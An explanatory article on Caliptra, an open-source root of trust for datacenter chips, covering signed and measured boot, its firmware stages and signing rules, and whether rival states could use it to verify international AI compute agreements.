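# Caliptra: an open root of trust for datacenter chips, its signed and measured boot, and its use in verifying AI agreements

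## Signed boot, measured boot and the Caliptra project

Caliptra is an open-source design for a small security block inside datacenter chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022, and CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware consortium under the Linux Foundation, hosts its source code. When a chip powers on, the block runs its own firmware only if that firmware carries valid digital signatures. It also records what the chip booted and can later send an outsider that record, signed with a key unique to the chip.

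Cloud companies wanted a consistent way to check the processors in their own datacenters. It is less clear whether two rival governments could use the same block to check an agreement about AI chips, because each would have to trust a report from hardware that the other may have designed or may physically hold.

### Firmware, hashes, signatures and fuses

A modern processor is a system on a chip (SoC), a single product that combines compute cores, memory controllers and several small management processors. AI accelerators, the chips built for AI computation such as GPUs and TPUs, are SoCs. Before an accelerator can do useful work, it has to load firmware, the low-level code that configures the hardware and starts everything else. Firmware is usually stored outside the processor, and vendors (the companies that design and sell the chips) sometimes replace it to fix bugs. Anyone who can replace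 the firmware can change how the chip behaves without altering its circuits.

The circuits also begin as source code. Engineers describe them in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which design software turns into a layout that a factory can manufacture. Once the chip is made, nobody can edit the circuits or the ROM, a block of code that the factory fixes into the chip. Fuses are the one partial exception, because each is a bit that can be set once, in the factory or later, but never reset.

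A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Caliptra mostly uses a standard function called SHA-384, which turns an input of any length into a 48-byte hash. Changing a single bit of the input produces a completely different hash, and there is no practical way to construct a second file with the same one. Two parties can therefore check whether they hold the same firmware by comparing their hashes.

Digital signatures build on this. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. To sign a file, the signer hashes it and combines the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that a holder of the private key approved exactly those bytes, but the signature is not evidence of what the bytes do.

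An attacker could try to cheat the signature check by supplying a forged public key along with the forged firmware. Vendors prevent this with fuses. Caliptra's fuses hold a hash of the vendor's public keys, because the full keys can be thousands of bytes long. The firmware package carries the full keys, and the chip hashes them and compares the result with the hash in its fuses before relying on the keys.

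Each of these checks is carried out by a component that could itself be corrupt. The chain of checks has to end somewhere, at a small part of the system that everyone must trust because nothing beneath it checks it. Engineers call this part the root of trust. When the Open Compute Project, an industry body for datacenter hardware, announced Caliptra, it complained that roots of trust differed from chip to chip in the protection they gave, and that companies had compensated with separate security chips on the motherboard. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the current specification (revision 2.1), notes that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can defeat such a chip by inserting a small device on the wires that carry the firmware. A root of trust inside the processor is much harder, though not impossible, to get around.

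### Two ways to start a chip

*Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin et al., 2026), a paper on finding bugs in boot code, describes signed boot, which most engineers call secure boot, as a chain. Code in ROM checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, using a public key fixed by the ROM or the fuses. If the signature is valid, that firmware runs and checks the next piece in the same way, and so on to the last. If a signature fails, the firmware does not run.

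Measured boot is also a chain, but it can continue even if a stage isn't approved. Each stage hashes the next one before running it and stores the hash, called a measurement. If code ran before it was hashed, it could falsify its own entry. The chip later signs the stored measurements with its own key and sends them to the verifier, the party that requested the report. This step is called attestation. The verifier compares each measurement with a reference value, which is the hash it expects from approved firmware.

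In signed boot, the chip accepts or rejects code at startup using a rule the vendor built into it. Measured boot lets an outsider judge the code afterwards by whatever standard it likes. A cloud company that buys accelerators may well be content with the vendor's approval, but a government that distrusts the vendor, or the state in which the vendor operates, cannot rely on it.

Three firmware images illustrate the difference between signed and measured boot. Suppose a vendor has published the source code of its accelerator firmware, and an outside reviewer has read the code, compiled it and recorded the hash of the result as a reference value. The first image is the published version, signed by the vendor. The second is a copy altered by an intruder, who has no signing key, to disable a counter that records how heavily the chip is used. The third comes from the vendor, whose engineers have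 added an undisclosed function that makes the counter read low and have signed the result with the real key.

| Firmware image | Signed boot alone | Measured boot alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Runs; an outsider receives no evidence of this | Runs; the report matches the reference value | Runs; the report matches the reference value |
| Altered and unsigned | Does not run | Runs; the report shows an unknown hash | Does not run |
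| Vendor-signed, with an undisclosed function | Runs; an outsider receives no warning | Runs; the report shows an unknown hash | Runs; the report shows an unknown hash |

Vendors invented signed boot to catch altered firmware, and it does this well. If an intruder leaves the vendor's old signature attached to an altered image, the check fails because the signature matches only the original bytes. Measured boot on its own lets the altered firmware run and relies on a verifier to notice, which may take hours or months if nobody asks for a report.

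Against the vendor-signed image, measured boot helps the outsider and signed boot does not, since the party under suspicion holds the signing key. Measured boot does not stop this firmware from running, but the extra function changes the hash, so the outsider can detect it. Detection depends on where the reference hash came from. If a verifier accepts the vendor's own list of approved hashes, the doctored image will be on the list and its hash will match. The reviewer in the example catches the change only because somebody other than the vendor read the source and compiled it.

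Even then, an unknown hash shows only that the firmware differs from the reviewed version, not how it differs. To the verifier, a harmless security patch that the vendor issued last week would look the same as the false counter. For measurements to be useful between parties that distrust each other, the verifier needs a reviewed reference value for every legitimate release soon after it appears.

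The last two columns of the table give the same result for the vendor-signed image, but signatures still help a verifier who gets reports in two ways. First, they prevent attacks as well as helping to detect them, because with both methods in place, an intruder without a key cannot run anything. Second, they protect the firmware that receives and holds the measurements of other firmware. If an attacker could replace that firmware, the record would be worth little. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that a malicious version of Caliptra's firmware could alter the measurements it holds in working memory for other parts of the chip, although it could not erase the hardware's evidence that the malicious version had run. With signature checks, only people who hold the keys could plant such a version.

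The key holders are still a risk, and for an agreement between states they are the main worry. A chip that only checks signatures would accept any image the vendor had signed, so it would be of little use to the other side.

### The block and its three stages

The name Caliptra comes from the Spanish word for a root cap, the tip of a plant's root. CHIPS Alliance expects Caliptra to occupy less than one square millimetre of a large SoC. It has its own processor, separate from those that do the chip's main work. This processor is a small 32-bit core called VeeR EL2, which CHIPS Alliance also publishes as open source. Caliptra also contains cryptographic circuits and a protected store for keys. The rest of the SoC cannot access Caliptra's internals directly. Instead, it places a command in a shared buffer, called the mailbox, and waits for an answer.

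Caliptra's code runs in three stages. The first is the ROM, which never changes. When the chip powers on, Caliptra's core is among the first processors to start, and its ROM waits for a firmware package. The ROM checks the package's signatures from the vendor and the owner (the party that operates the chip). It then compares the hash of each firmware image with a signed table of contents, records the measurements and passes control to the second stage, the first mutable code (FMC). The FMC is short firmware that mainly measures the third stage, the runtime, and gives it a cryptographic identity that depends on that measurement, so different runtime firmware gets different keys. The runtime stays active for as long as the chip is on. MacDonald and colleagues count more than 100 mailbox commands that it handles, including those for storing and reporting measurements.

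Caliptra is designed for many kinds of devices. CHIPS Alliance lists CPUs, GPUs and TPUs, and the 2.1 specification also covers network cards and storage drives. In the specification, CPUs have top priority, and accelerators appear further down as "other examples". Nothing in Caliptra is specific to AI. It provides services for powering up a system or starting a task, and the data that the chip processes does not pass through it.

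Caliptra's official scope was very narrow at first. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* 1.0 specification covers only storing and reporting measurements and giving each chip an identity under which to sign the reports. It leaves installing updates and recovering from corrupted firmware to other components, on the grounds that an attacker with physical access can easily defeat these functions wherever they are, so excluding them from the block does not reduce security. The narrow scope was also tactical. A small, fixed block is easier for competing companies to agree on and publish, and CHIPS Alliance intends integrators to adopt the reference code without modification.

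Version 2 added the Caliptra subsystem, a larger assembly around the original block that takes on the update and recovery roles. Both versions leave some matters unspecified, including how a chip company fits the design to a particular factory's process and what physical protection it builds around the block.

### In what sense Caliptra is a hybrid

Caliptra uses both signed and measured boot for its own firmware, which consists of the FMC and the runtime. CHIPS Alliance requires this firmware to pass a signature check and run as part of a chain that starts in Caliptra's ROM. It requires all other firmware on the SoC to be *measured* into that chain, so the basic guarantee for that firmware is only a record of it. This includes an accelerator's main firmware, which would contain the usage counter in the example above.

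How much more than a record the chip provides depends on which of two modes the vendor has built.

In passive mode, Caliptra records measurements while the SoC boots itself. The SoC's ROM and Caliptra's ROM start together. The SoC sends Caliptra's firmware to Caliptra through the mailbox, and Caliptra's ROM checks, measures and starts it. Each stage of the SoC's firmware then fetches the next stage, authenticates it, measures it and sends the measurement to Caliptra before running it. The SoC does this authentication and measurement with code that the vendor wrote and may not have published. Caliptra has to accept the hashes it receives without verifying them. CHIPS Alliance includes "SoC sends manipulated measurements to Caliptra" as an attack path in its list of threats and leaves the mitigations column blank.

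In subsystem mode, Caliptra also authorises the SoC's firmware. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) describes Caliptra as a root of trust for measurements in passive mode and as "THE RoT of the SoC" in subsystem mode.

1. A management controller on the circuit board streams Caliptra's firmware into the chip, and Caliptra's ROM checks, measures and starts it.
2. The controller sends a signed list of the SoC's approved firmware, the SoC manifest. Caliptra checks the signature and measures the list.
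3. The controller sends firmware for the manufacturer control unit, a second small processor that runs the vendor's own management code. Caliptra writes this firmware into memory that the control unit cannot yet reach, hashes it and compares the hash with the manifest. Only after a match does Caliptra open the memory and let the control unit execute.
4. The control unit fetches the remaining firmware for the SoC and submits each piece to Caliptra, which hashes it, looks it up in the manifest and sets a "go" bit if it matches.

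Here Caliptra computes the hashes itself, so a verifier no longer has to trust hashes reported by the SoC. The control is tighter at the start of this sequence than at the end. For the control unit, the subsystem's hardware keeps the memory closed until Caliptra approves. For the firmware in the final step, the vendor has to design the surrounding chip so that nothing runs before its "go" bit is set. CHIPS Alliance makes recommendations for this design but treats it as specific to each SoC.

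The modes have also become slightly less distinct. In passive mode the SoC can use Caliptra to verify a signature, and version 1.2 added commands for authorising firmware against a manifest. But the SoC's own boot code still requests these checks and loads the firmware.

In passive mode, Caliptra would not itself stop the altered, unsigned version of the accelerator's main firmware. The vendor's separate boot system would have to do that, and if it failed, Caliptra would at best hold a measurement of the altered code. In subsystem mode, Caliptra would not approve the altered firmware. The vendor-signed image with the false counter would run in either mode if the vendor had put its hash in the manifest, and the evidence against it would be a measurement that an outsider would have to recognise as wrong.

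### Versions from 2022 to 2026

The four founding companies presented Caliptra at the Open Compute Project's summit in San Jose in October 2022, where they released a 0.5 specification for comment and early RTL. The project joined CHIPS Alliance on 13 December 2022. The alliance took over the RTL, firmware and test suite, while the Open Compute Project kept the hardware specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2022).

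The roadmap in the project's slides, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, puts the first full versions in February 2024 (1.0), September 2024 (1.1) and April 2025 (2.0). Version 1.0 delivered the two original roles, measurement and identity, and 1.1 mainly made signature checks faster. Version 2.0 made larger changes, introducing the subsystem and letting vendors sign Caliptra's firmware with ML-DSA, a signature method meant to withstand quantum computers, alongside the conventional kind.

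CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the RTL for version 2.1 on 15 October 2025. The release added ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant method for exchanging keys, and a scheme for managing the encryption keys of storage drives. Neither changes how a chip boots or what it reports. The 2.1 specification is unfinished in places and still contains editors' notes marked "FIXME". One of them concerns a step in subsystem boot. The engineers were still analysing its effect on security and might remove it.

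Version 2.1 is the newest version in *Caliptra releases*, CHIPS Alliance's official list. Work on 2.2 was under way by August 2026, when CHIPS Alliance (2026) advertised conference talks on the new version's support for loading firmware over USB and the expanded testing of its hardware design. Version 2.2 appears not to have been formally released by early December 2026.

A chip's Caliptra hardware version matters to a verifier because firmware updates cannot change it. According to CHIPS Alliance, a chip with version 1.0 hardware can run Caliptra firmware up to version 1.2, but 2.0 firmware needs 2.0 hardware, and only 2.0 and later support subsystem mode. Vendors that adopt the newer hardware may still choose passive mode, but an accelerator built with a 1.x block will always be limited to it.

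## The argument for Caliptra as a neutral base for AI agreements

The idea of using a block like Caliptra between governments comes mostly from AI policy researchers, who ran into a problem with secrecy while looking for ways to verify an international AI agreement.

### Checking an agreement without exposing secrets

Suppose two rival states agree to limit how much computing power anyone may use to train a single AI model. Each will want evidence that the other is complying. The most direct evidence would be the other side's code, training data and finished models, but no state would willingly hand these to a competitor. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, warn that such openness could make the race worse by speeding up the transfer of technology between rivals. An independent inspectorate could examine everything and publish only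 its verdict, but Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find one that all the major powers trusted.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU's AI Act, a US executive order revoked in January 2025, and Britain's voluntary arrangements all relied on computing figures that developers reported themselves. None included an independent technical way to check those figures.

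Chips may offer a way around this. Large training runs need thousands of accelerators, and an accelerator could sign a narrow statement about its own work. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a statement that a model took fewer than a certain number of FLOP to train. (A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic, and researchers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP.) The other side would learn only that the run stayed under the limit.

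Governments have begun to discuss agreements on AI. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump said the two had agreed that AI needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI that would include independent checks.

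### The FlexHEG proposal

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) is one detailed plan for verification through hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) set it out in an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, and a three-part version for ARIA, a British research agency, followed in April 2025.

In this design, each accelerator sits inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, and everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through it. To check a limit on training, the guarantee processor counts the operations that went into each intermediate result and attaches a signed receipt before the result moves to another accelerator. Adding up the receipts, from the model's random starting point to its final version, gives the total for the whole run. The processors can then sign a simpler claim for outsiders,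 for example that training the model with a certain hash took fewer operations than the limit.

The mechanism is meant to do the job of the missing inspectorate, so the FlexHEG reports require a fully open-source design that every party can audit, and resistance to tampering even by states. The 2024 report also rules out "phoning home", so the device would send nothing out without its owner's permission. To prevent any one party from changing the rules, the processor would hold a list of *n* approved signers and accept an update only if at least *k* of them had signed it.

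Under this signing rule, if chips had to install each update to keep running, a large enough group of signers could impose ever harsher rules on everyone else. The 2024 report therefore suggests letting owners go back to a permanently approved basic version. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) acknowledges that if someone later found a security flaw in the basic version, nobody could fix it without the users' cooperation.

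FlexHEG would also be slow to arrive. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building such hardware into all the leading accelerator designs might take one to four years, and that older chips would then stay useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Even if manufacturers had started in April 2025, when the estimate appeared, unmodified accelerators would have stayed useful until at least the end of 2028. A security block that chip companies were already adopting for commercial reasons would have a head start.

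### What the proposals say about Caliptra

Few works on verifying AI agreements name Caliptra, and those that do tend to give it a sentence or a citation.

The earliest of these papers, Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), makes the most direct case. It proposed that AI chips keep logs of their use that inspectors could later check. The scheme depends on chips that boot only signed firmware and protect their signing keys from theft. Shavit argued that chip designers should use open-source roots of trust, because verifiers who distrust the designer could then confirm that there are no backdoors. The paper's examples were Google's OpenTitan project and Caliptra, which its four founding companies had agreed to integrate. The argument slightly overstates what openness achieves, because a verifier who finds no backdoor in the published source code has still not examined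 the manufactured chip.

In the FlexHEG reports, Caliptra is a possible starting point for a guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues recommend developing an open-source one and say that this could include extending OpenTitan or Caliptra. Petrie and Aarne cite Caliptra among existing designs that could meet at least a minimal version of their requirements. Ansari says the reports recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra, which slightly overstates their position. He also rates the whole FlexHEG scheme as still needing research and development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists OpenTitan in its bibliography.

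Caliptra as it stands could not be a guarantee processor, because the accelerator's data bypasses it, so it would have nothing to count. It is also far too weak. Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor that can recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU, and Caliptra has only one small core. They estimate that designing a suitable block would take 10 to 40 person-years.

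Shavit's use of Caliptra is closer to what the block does. Other firmware on the accelerator would keep the logs, and Caliptra would supply evidence that this version of the firmware was running. This version of the argument is more promising because it needs no new security block.

There is more writing on the general idea of having a chip report on itself. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list this as one of six ways to verify an agreement, along with devices that tap network traffic, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and espionage. They think on-chip features offer the clearest view of what an accelerator is computing, because every other method must infer this from outside. The basic requirements are signed boot that nobody can secretly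 disable and a private key that the chip's operator cannot read. With both, approved firmware could keep a complete record of the chip's work and sign it.

Baker and colleagues are much less confident that current chips are secure enough. They note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Chip companies also have commercial reasons to put speed ahead of security, and hardware flaws usually last for the life of the chip. Replacing four million NVIDIA H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will have flaws that nobody can repair, though they say existing mechanisms might turn out to be good enough.

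One of Baker and colleagues' complaints favours a design like Caliptra, which is a region of a chip dedicated entirely to security. They found that leading AI chips such as NVIDIA's lacked such a region, and the security experts they interviewed often said that chips would be safer with one. Baker and colleagues also judge that firmware is relatively straightforward to check remotely if the hardware underneath is secure, so most of the difficulty lies in the hardware.

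### The case for not trusting the chip

Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks this approach is a mistake. In the working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya advises researchers to stop prioritizing processors that two rival states could both trust. Cankaya instead proposes a system that fits around existing AI hardware.

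1. Simple devices tap the network link into a group of servers and hash all the traffic.
2. Both states receive the hashes. The state that owns the servers keeps the traffic itself.
3. Later, the other state picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the matching traffic inside a sealed facility on its own site.
4. Each state has its own trusted computer in the facility. Both computers rerun the AI work in question and check it against the rules.
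5. The facility releases a result only if the two computers agree.

The only parts that both states have to inspect and trust are simple analog ones, such as the glass splitters that copy a light signal into two fibres.

Cankaya gives several reasons for avoiding shared chips. A new treaty might need verification within weeks or months, but accelerators take years to develop. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding any circuits, and that the change is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and by Cankaya's account they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Few states would expect a commercial vendor to resist pressure from a foreign government, let alone from the vendor's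 own.

The Caliptra block is tiny next to an accelerator, which makes it a better candidate than most, but it is still a working computer with its own firmware, far from "extremely minimal". The objection is strongest if Caliptra would be the only evidence. Cankaya's design allows signing keys and tamper-evident seals but forbids relying on them as the sole defence.

The alternative is also unproven. It needs guards or cameras watching the hardware continuously, and it works best if nearly all the traffic leaving a group of servers can be reproduced from what went in. Cankaya leaves open whether that is feasible. Caliptra could still be useful as one source of evidence among several, even if Cankaya is right that no state should make a treaty depend on it.

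### Country A, Country B and firmware F

An imaginary agreement helps show what would be required. Country A operates 10,000 accelerators bought from a vendor in Country B, and each contains Caliptra. Under the agreement, the accelerators may run only one version of their main firmware, called F, which logs large training runs. F might follow Shavit's scheme, which, as Ansari describes it, saves snapshots of the model at intervals and stores their hashes for inspectors. Country B is the verifier and regularly checks the accelerators' reports against the reference value for F.

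A might instead load a version of F that ignores certain training runs, perhaps on only a few hundred accelerators, and try to make the reports look normal.

B could also abuse the arrangement, because the vendor is in its territory. It could forge reports to accuse A of a violation that never happened, or have the vendor slip spying code into a security update. Petrie and Aarne also worry about subtle errors that slow a rival's AI work, similar to the sabotage by Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. So A has as much reason to distrust the arrangement as B does, although A is the one under inspection.

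Neither state needs perfect security. Under a rule that Cankaya borrows from cryptography, a state has no incentive to cheat if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, is greater than the expected gain. A modest chance of detection per chip can be enough when there are many chips. If A ran forbidden firmware on 100 of its 10,000 accelerators and B could examine 300 chosen at random, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 100. Truthful reports from all 10,000 would be better still, but B has to know that they are truthful.

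The speed of detection also matters. Petrie and colleagues describe a simple model in which an agreement is stable if a cheat would have at most a 75% chance of winning the AI race before the others reacted, an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning is worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as the agreement. These figures are close to break-even. If defeat and catastrophe both count as worth nothing, the expected value of cheating is 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, times that of staying in. Slower detection would raise the chance of winning and make cheating more attractive. The inputs are guesses, and a state that badly wanted to win would value winning at much more than 1.5 times the agreement.

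The threat of getting caught also deters A much less if A can plausibly blame an unknown measurement on a fault or a late update. Cankaya therefore proposes testing the system for false alarms beforehand and agreeing on a procedure for investigating each mismatch.

### Seven conditions for a neutral base

None of these works states what Caliptra would have to do for A and B to rely on it, but together their requirements and objections imply seven conditions.

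1. Neither country can change the firmware alone. If the vendor's signature is enough, B can lean on the vendor to approve a version of F that spies on A. If A's signature is enough, A can remove the logging. Baker and colleagues note that the vendor normally gives approval, and suggest that it may be feasible to transfer this power to the verifier. In the example that would hand it to B, which A could hardly accept. The FlexHEG signing rule fits better, with both signatures required, although each country could then block an urgent security fix.

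2. Every change to the firmware shows in the report. When A replaces F, even briefly, B has to see a different measurement. Otherwise A could load F shortly before each check and remove it afterwards. Baker and colleagues suggest a secure counter that records every swap, or checks at random times with too short a deadline for A to reload F. They also warn that firmware which helps to measure itself might hide its own changes.

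3. The maker cannot forge reports. A signed report is only as good as the secrecy of the key that signed it. If the vendor kept copies of the chips' private keys, or could vouch for chips that don't exist, B would be able to manufacture evidence of a violation. With the roles reversed, and the vendor in A, the danger would be false evidence of compliance.

4. The report covers what the agreement limits. Proof that F is running helps B only if F notices every large training run, including one that A has divided among many accelerators. Some rules would need far more than F's logs. Cankaya argues that a total such as training FLOP reveals little about whether a state is using only approved models, or using them only for permitted purposes. Petrie and colleagues concede that a chip searching software for weaknesses cannot tell whether its user means to repair them or exploit them.

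5. Both countries can check the code and the silicon against the public design. A needs to know that the vendor added nothing to the accelerators it sold, and B needs to know that the chips answering its requests are the ones it thinks they are. The 2024 FlexHEG report suggests comparing the open design with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. A perfect copy of Caliptra would not settle the matter, however. Baker and colleagues point out that a root of trust could be a decoy, present on the chip but not connected in a way that controls anything.

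6. The design withstands the state that holds the chip. A has the accelerators in its own buildings, along with laboratories and plenty of time. Ansari finds a substantial though narrowing gap between the attestation that cloud companies use today and the kind that could resist a state with physical access. Ansari's proposed standard is that tampering should leave evidence for inspectors, as in nuclear safeguards, which is one reason why many proposals add tamper-evident enclosures.

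7. Both countries have such chips and a say in the design. A real agreement would probably limit B too, and A would want the same evidence from B's accelerators. That is hard if one country depends on home-grown chips without Caliptra, perhaps because export controls keep it from buying the newest foreign ones. Petrie and colleagues envisage experts from each side reviewing every design decision with the other. But a seat at the table is also an opportunity, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could use it to introduce weaknesses that its partners would struggle to find.

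Caliptra would not have to satisfy all seven on its own. A network tap might reveal a large training run that F had missed, and inspectors could look for signs of tampering. B would need other methods for any accelerators that A had never declared, because B cannot request a report from a chip it doesn't know about. For those, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction.

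## Who can authorise firmware: vendor and owner signatures

The first condition for a neutral base is that neither country can change an accelerator's firmware alone. Caliptra's design comes close to meeting this condition. Its ROM runs Caliptra firmware only if both the vendor and the owner have signed it, and CHIPS Alliance describes the aim as "dual signature verification of equal imposition". In the running example, the vendor is in Country B and the owner is Country A, so each country controls one of the two signatures. But the owner's signature provides little protection unless the chip's fuses hold the owner's key, and the two-signature rule does not automatically cover F, the main firmware that the agreement is about.

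### How the ROM checks a package

A Caliptra firmware package contains, in order, a preamble with public keys and signatures, a short header, a table of contents, and two firmware images (the FMC and the runtime). CHIPS Alliance explains that the signatures cover only the header. This is enough because the header contains a hash of the table of contents, and the table contains a hash of each image.

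The vendor and the owner each sign twice, once with ECDSA, a common method based on elliptic curves, and once with a quantum-resistant method, either ML-DSA or LMS. The owner has one key of each kind, but the vendor can have several. The package lists hashes of up to four ECDSA keys for the vendor, along with up to four ML-DSA keys or 32 LMS keys, and marks one key of each kind as active.

The ROM then goes through these steps:

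1. It hashes the vendor's key lists and compares the result with a hash in the chip's fuses.
2. It hashes the two active vendor keys and checks that they match their entries in the lists.
3. It hashes the owner's public keys and compares the result with the owner-key fuse, if that fuse holds a value.
4. It reads the fuses that record revoked keys and rejects the package if either active vendor key is among them.
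5. It verifies the vendor's two signatures on the header.
6. It verifies the owner's two signatures on the header.
7. It hashes the table of contents and compares the result with the header.
8. It hashes the FMC and the runtime and compares the results with the table of contents.
9. It compares the firmware's security version number with a minimum in the fuses and rejects anything lower.

Caliptra's firmware does not start if any check fails at power-on. But on a chip that the factory has not yet provisioned, the ROM does not enforce the vendor-key hash or the minimum version.

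The owner can also replace the runtime while the chip is on. The ROM then repeats the whole check and also requires the signing keys and the FMC to be the same as at power-on, so an intruder who gets into a running machine cannot switch it to a different owner's key. If the new package fails, the chip keeps using the old runtime.

### When the owner-key fuse is blank

CHIPS Alliance makes the owner-key fuse optional. If the fuse is blank, the ROM still requires an owner signature but accepts whichever owner key came in the package. Anyone can then generate a new key pair, sign a vendor-approved package with it, and pass the signature check. The vendor can do this too, so in practice it can authorise firmware alone.

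Once the fuse holds a hash, only packages signed with the matching keys will run. If B's vendor signs a malicious version of Caliptra's firmware, it will not start on A's accelerators without A's signature, and if A writes a version that falsifies measurements, it will not start without the vendor's. The design can therefore meet the first condition for Caliptra's own firmware.

Caliptra's signed report includes the owner's key and shows whether that key came from the fuses. That might be enough for a cloud company that checks every machine before using it. It would be less satisfactory for someone verifying an AI agreement, who would learn of an unwanted change only after the firmware had run.

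A's protection also depends on some of the vendor's code. In subsystem mode, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification*, the manufacturer control unit's ROM copies fuse values into registers for Caliptra, including the owner's hash if it is not zero. For chips that seek certification under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules, CHIPS Alliance requires a hardware circuit to copy the vendor-key hash, but not the owner's hash. A dishonest vendor could build a control unit that sometimes leaves the owner's register empty. Caliptra's report would show the change, but A would be wise to inspect the control unit's ROM before relying on the veto.

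B worries instead that A's spies could steal the vendor's key, since a company, not B's government, holds it. A could then produce both signatures.

### Stolen keys and old versions

A vendor that loses control of a key can revoke it by burning that key's revocation fuse, which disables the key permanently. CHIPS Alliance's *Integrator's Guide*, which covers subsystem mode, describes 16 slots, each with its own hash of a set of vendor keys. It allows 16 LMS revocation bits per slot, while the main specification has 32. The control unit normally uses the first working slot, but a signal on one of the chip's configuration pins makes it use the second. This lets an operator test a new set of keys, and go back if something breaks, before burning any fuses.

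These slots are convenient for a datacenter but slightly awkward for a treaty, because each filled slot adds another set of keys that could authorise firmware, and A controls the circuit boards. Both countries would need to know who holds the keys for every slot, and they might want the vendor to invalidate unused slots before delivery.

Revocation also needs the operator's help. The operator installs firmware signed with a new key, and this firmware then burns the fuse for the old one. CHIPS Alliance is still developing the part that does this automatically. If A had stolen a vendor key, it would not install the update. B would do better to check the report, which gives the position of the vendor key that approved the running firmware, and reject it if that key is the stolen one.

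Burning the same fuses could permanently disable an accelerator. If an update revoked every vendor key of one kind in every slot, the chip could never load Caliptra firmware again. CHIPS Alliance requires chip companies to control who can burn fuses in the field but lets them decide how. Before A signs an update, it should closely review any code that accesses the fuses.

Old signatures are harder to deal with than stolen keys. Suppose that A and the vendor both signed an early version of the runtime, and researchers later found a flaw that lets an attacker run any code. The signatures on that version remain valid, so A could reload it and use the flaw to run its own code without any new signatures.

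The security version number is meant to stop a chip from running older signed firmware with known flaws. The vendor raises the number when it fixes a serious flaw, and someone then burns fuses to raise the chip's minimum. The ROM then rejects releases below that minimum, even if their signatures are valid. CHIPS Alliance requires room for at least 64 increases, allots 128 bits to the counter and expects vendors to raise it sparingly.

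This protection has two gaps when the operator is the suspect. The ROM only compares the numbers, so A could install the fixed version, leave the minimum where it was and go back to the flawed one later. A could also turn the comparison off by burning a fuse, which would make every release the two sides had ever signed usable again, including the flawed ones. The fuse exists for machines in which a separate security chip tracks versions, and it can be burned by the vendor in the factory or by someone in the field. Caliptra reports both the minimum version and the state of this fuse. B should insist on seeing both and treat an accelerator with rollback protection turned off as a violation.

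### Who signs the accelerator's main firmware

In passive mode, Caliptra's owner key gives a customer no control over the firmware that the vendor's own boot system loads, because Caliptra isn't the one loading it. The vendor could choose to require the customer's signature on that firmware too, but Caliptra does not require this.

Subsystem mode extends the two-signature scheme to the SoC manifest, the signed list of approved firmware. CHIPS Alliance's *SOC Manifest* allows up to 127 image hashes in one list. The vendor and the owner each have separate keys for signing it, and the keys that sign Caliptra's firmware endorse these manifest keys. A company can therefore keep its main key in a vault and let another office sign the lists. IBM's *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* describes such key hierarchies as a way for an owner to delegate signing to other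 parties. For example, A could delegate signing to a joint office of the two countries, but it could also endorse a second manifest key for itself at any time.

The owner must always sign the list, but the vendor can opt out by clearing a flag in the manifest. Caliptra then accepts a list that only the owner has signed, and the vendor gives up its control over which firmware runs, as CHIPS Alliance acknowledges. This is reasonable for a cloud company that writes its own firmware. In the example it would be dangerous, because A could remove the logging from F and sign a new list that Caliptra would accept.

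A cannot clear the flag by itself, because the vendor normally signs the part of the manifest that contains it. That signature covers the keys and settings, however, and the list of images has signatures of its own. So if the vendor had ever waived its right for these chips, perhaps for a test batch, A could apparently combine the old waiver with any new list. To stop this, the vendor would have to give later manifests a higher version number and get the chip's minimum raised. (The manifest has its own version fuses.)

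Each entry in the list also has a flag that makes Caliptra skip the hash check for that image. If both countries signed a list with this flag set for F, Caliptra would not check F against the listed hash, so reviewers have to compare the settings as well as the hashes.

If the vendor's signature is required and the hash check is on, neither A nor the vendor alone can approve a replacement for F. This still assumes that the vendor wired the accelerator so that no firmware runs without Caliptra's approval.

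### Changing the owner

Burning a customer's key into fuses makes a chip hard to resell. In *Device Ownership Transfer*, a post on the project's site, CHIPS Alliance argues that this practice sends usable servers to landfill. The project is adding a more flexible system to subsystem mode, following an Open Compute Project specification by NVIDIA engineers Hillier and Zhang.

Their scheme gives the owner two keys. The code key checks the owner's signature on firmware. The locking key authorises changes to the code key. A chip can be in one of four states:

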